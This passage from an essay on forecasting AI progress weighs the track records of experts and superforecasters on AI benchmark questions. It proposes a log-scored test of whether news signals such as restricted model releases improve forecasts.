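The four results are not independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but counting them as a single surprise of average size gives only about 2.8 to 1. A forecaster who began undecided between the two groups would then be 74% confident in the experts on AI benchmarks, instead of 98%. That is a good reason to prefer the experts, but not to ignore everyone else.

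The experts' advantage didn't extend to the other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters tended to expect slow change, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so being right about benchmarks isn't a reason to trust someone's forecasts for the end of the century.

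Superforecasters have since changed their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters also disagree with each other: in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of them expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, although the median forecast was low. An individual's record on AI questions is therefore a better guide than whether they are a superforecaster.

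For a benchmark question, the best starting point may be a simple extrapolation of the trend. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat one. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still showed no clear advantage over the trend. From there, forecasters should give most weight to people with good records on AI. General forecasting skill deserves more weight on questions about laws, adoption and public opinion.

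### Has anyone tested non-benchmark evidence directly?

None of these track records isolates the value of non-benchmark evidence, and no published study seems to do so. The forecasters usually knew about benchmark scores, company announcements and the news, so the accuracy of their forecasts can't be attributed to any one source.

LEAP's panel happened to make its forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview and American officials had warned the banks. The best published time horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of just over three hours for the early version of Mythos Preview.

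The panel may have given the April news too little weight. At the current growth rate in METR's data, a horizon of about three hours in May would more than quadruple by the end of December. But the Forecasting Research Institute did not ask the panel the same question just before the Mythos announcement, so nobody knows how much the news changed their forecasts. Some panelists may also have relied on the scores Anthropic published at the launch, and a few may have answered after METR's result came out.

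A proper test would need forecasts recorded before and after each signal. LEAP already surveys its members every month and could run one along these lines:

1. Panel members keep an up-to-date forecast for each leading company's next model, such as the probability that it will be at least six months ahead of trend on a named index. Signals arrive without warning, so it is too late to ask for the first forecast once one has appeared.
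2. When a signal appears, members revise their forecasts within two days and before they see any new scores. Anyone with inside information declares it. In one earlier contest, a participant sat out the question on MMLU because they had known GPT-4's result for months.
3. Members also revise their forecasts on randomly chosen days without a signal. This shows how much forecasts improve just because people think again.
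4. A random half of the panel receives only the first-hand report, and the other half also receives the press coverage. If the second group moves further without becoming more accurate, its members are counting the same information twice.
5. An independent tester measures every model on tasks fixed in advance, including models that the public can't use. Otherwise the most interesting models, like Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, would have no score.

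The organisers could then score each revision by comparing the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

gain = log₂(probability after the signal / probability before it)

The forecaster who moves from 10% to 36% after a restricted release gains 1.8 points if the model turns out to be far ahead of trend. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses 0.5 points for cutting the probability of the true outcome from 90% to 64%. If 36% was the right probability, the average gain over many such cases is about 0.34 points. If restricted releases are so common that the right probability was only 12%, the forecaster loses 0.20 points on average and would have done better to ignore the news.

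Results would vary so much from one signal to the next that the panel would need about 40 independent signals before an average gain of 0.34 was two standard errors above zero. Restricted releases are far too rare to supply that many, so the organisers would have to pool them with official warnings, delays, staff reports and revenue figures. Even after several years, they might learn only whether such evidence helps on average, not which kinds help most.
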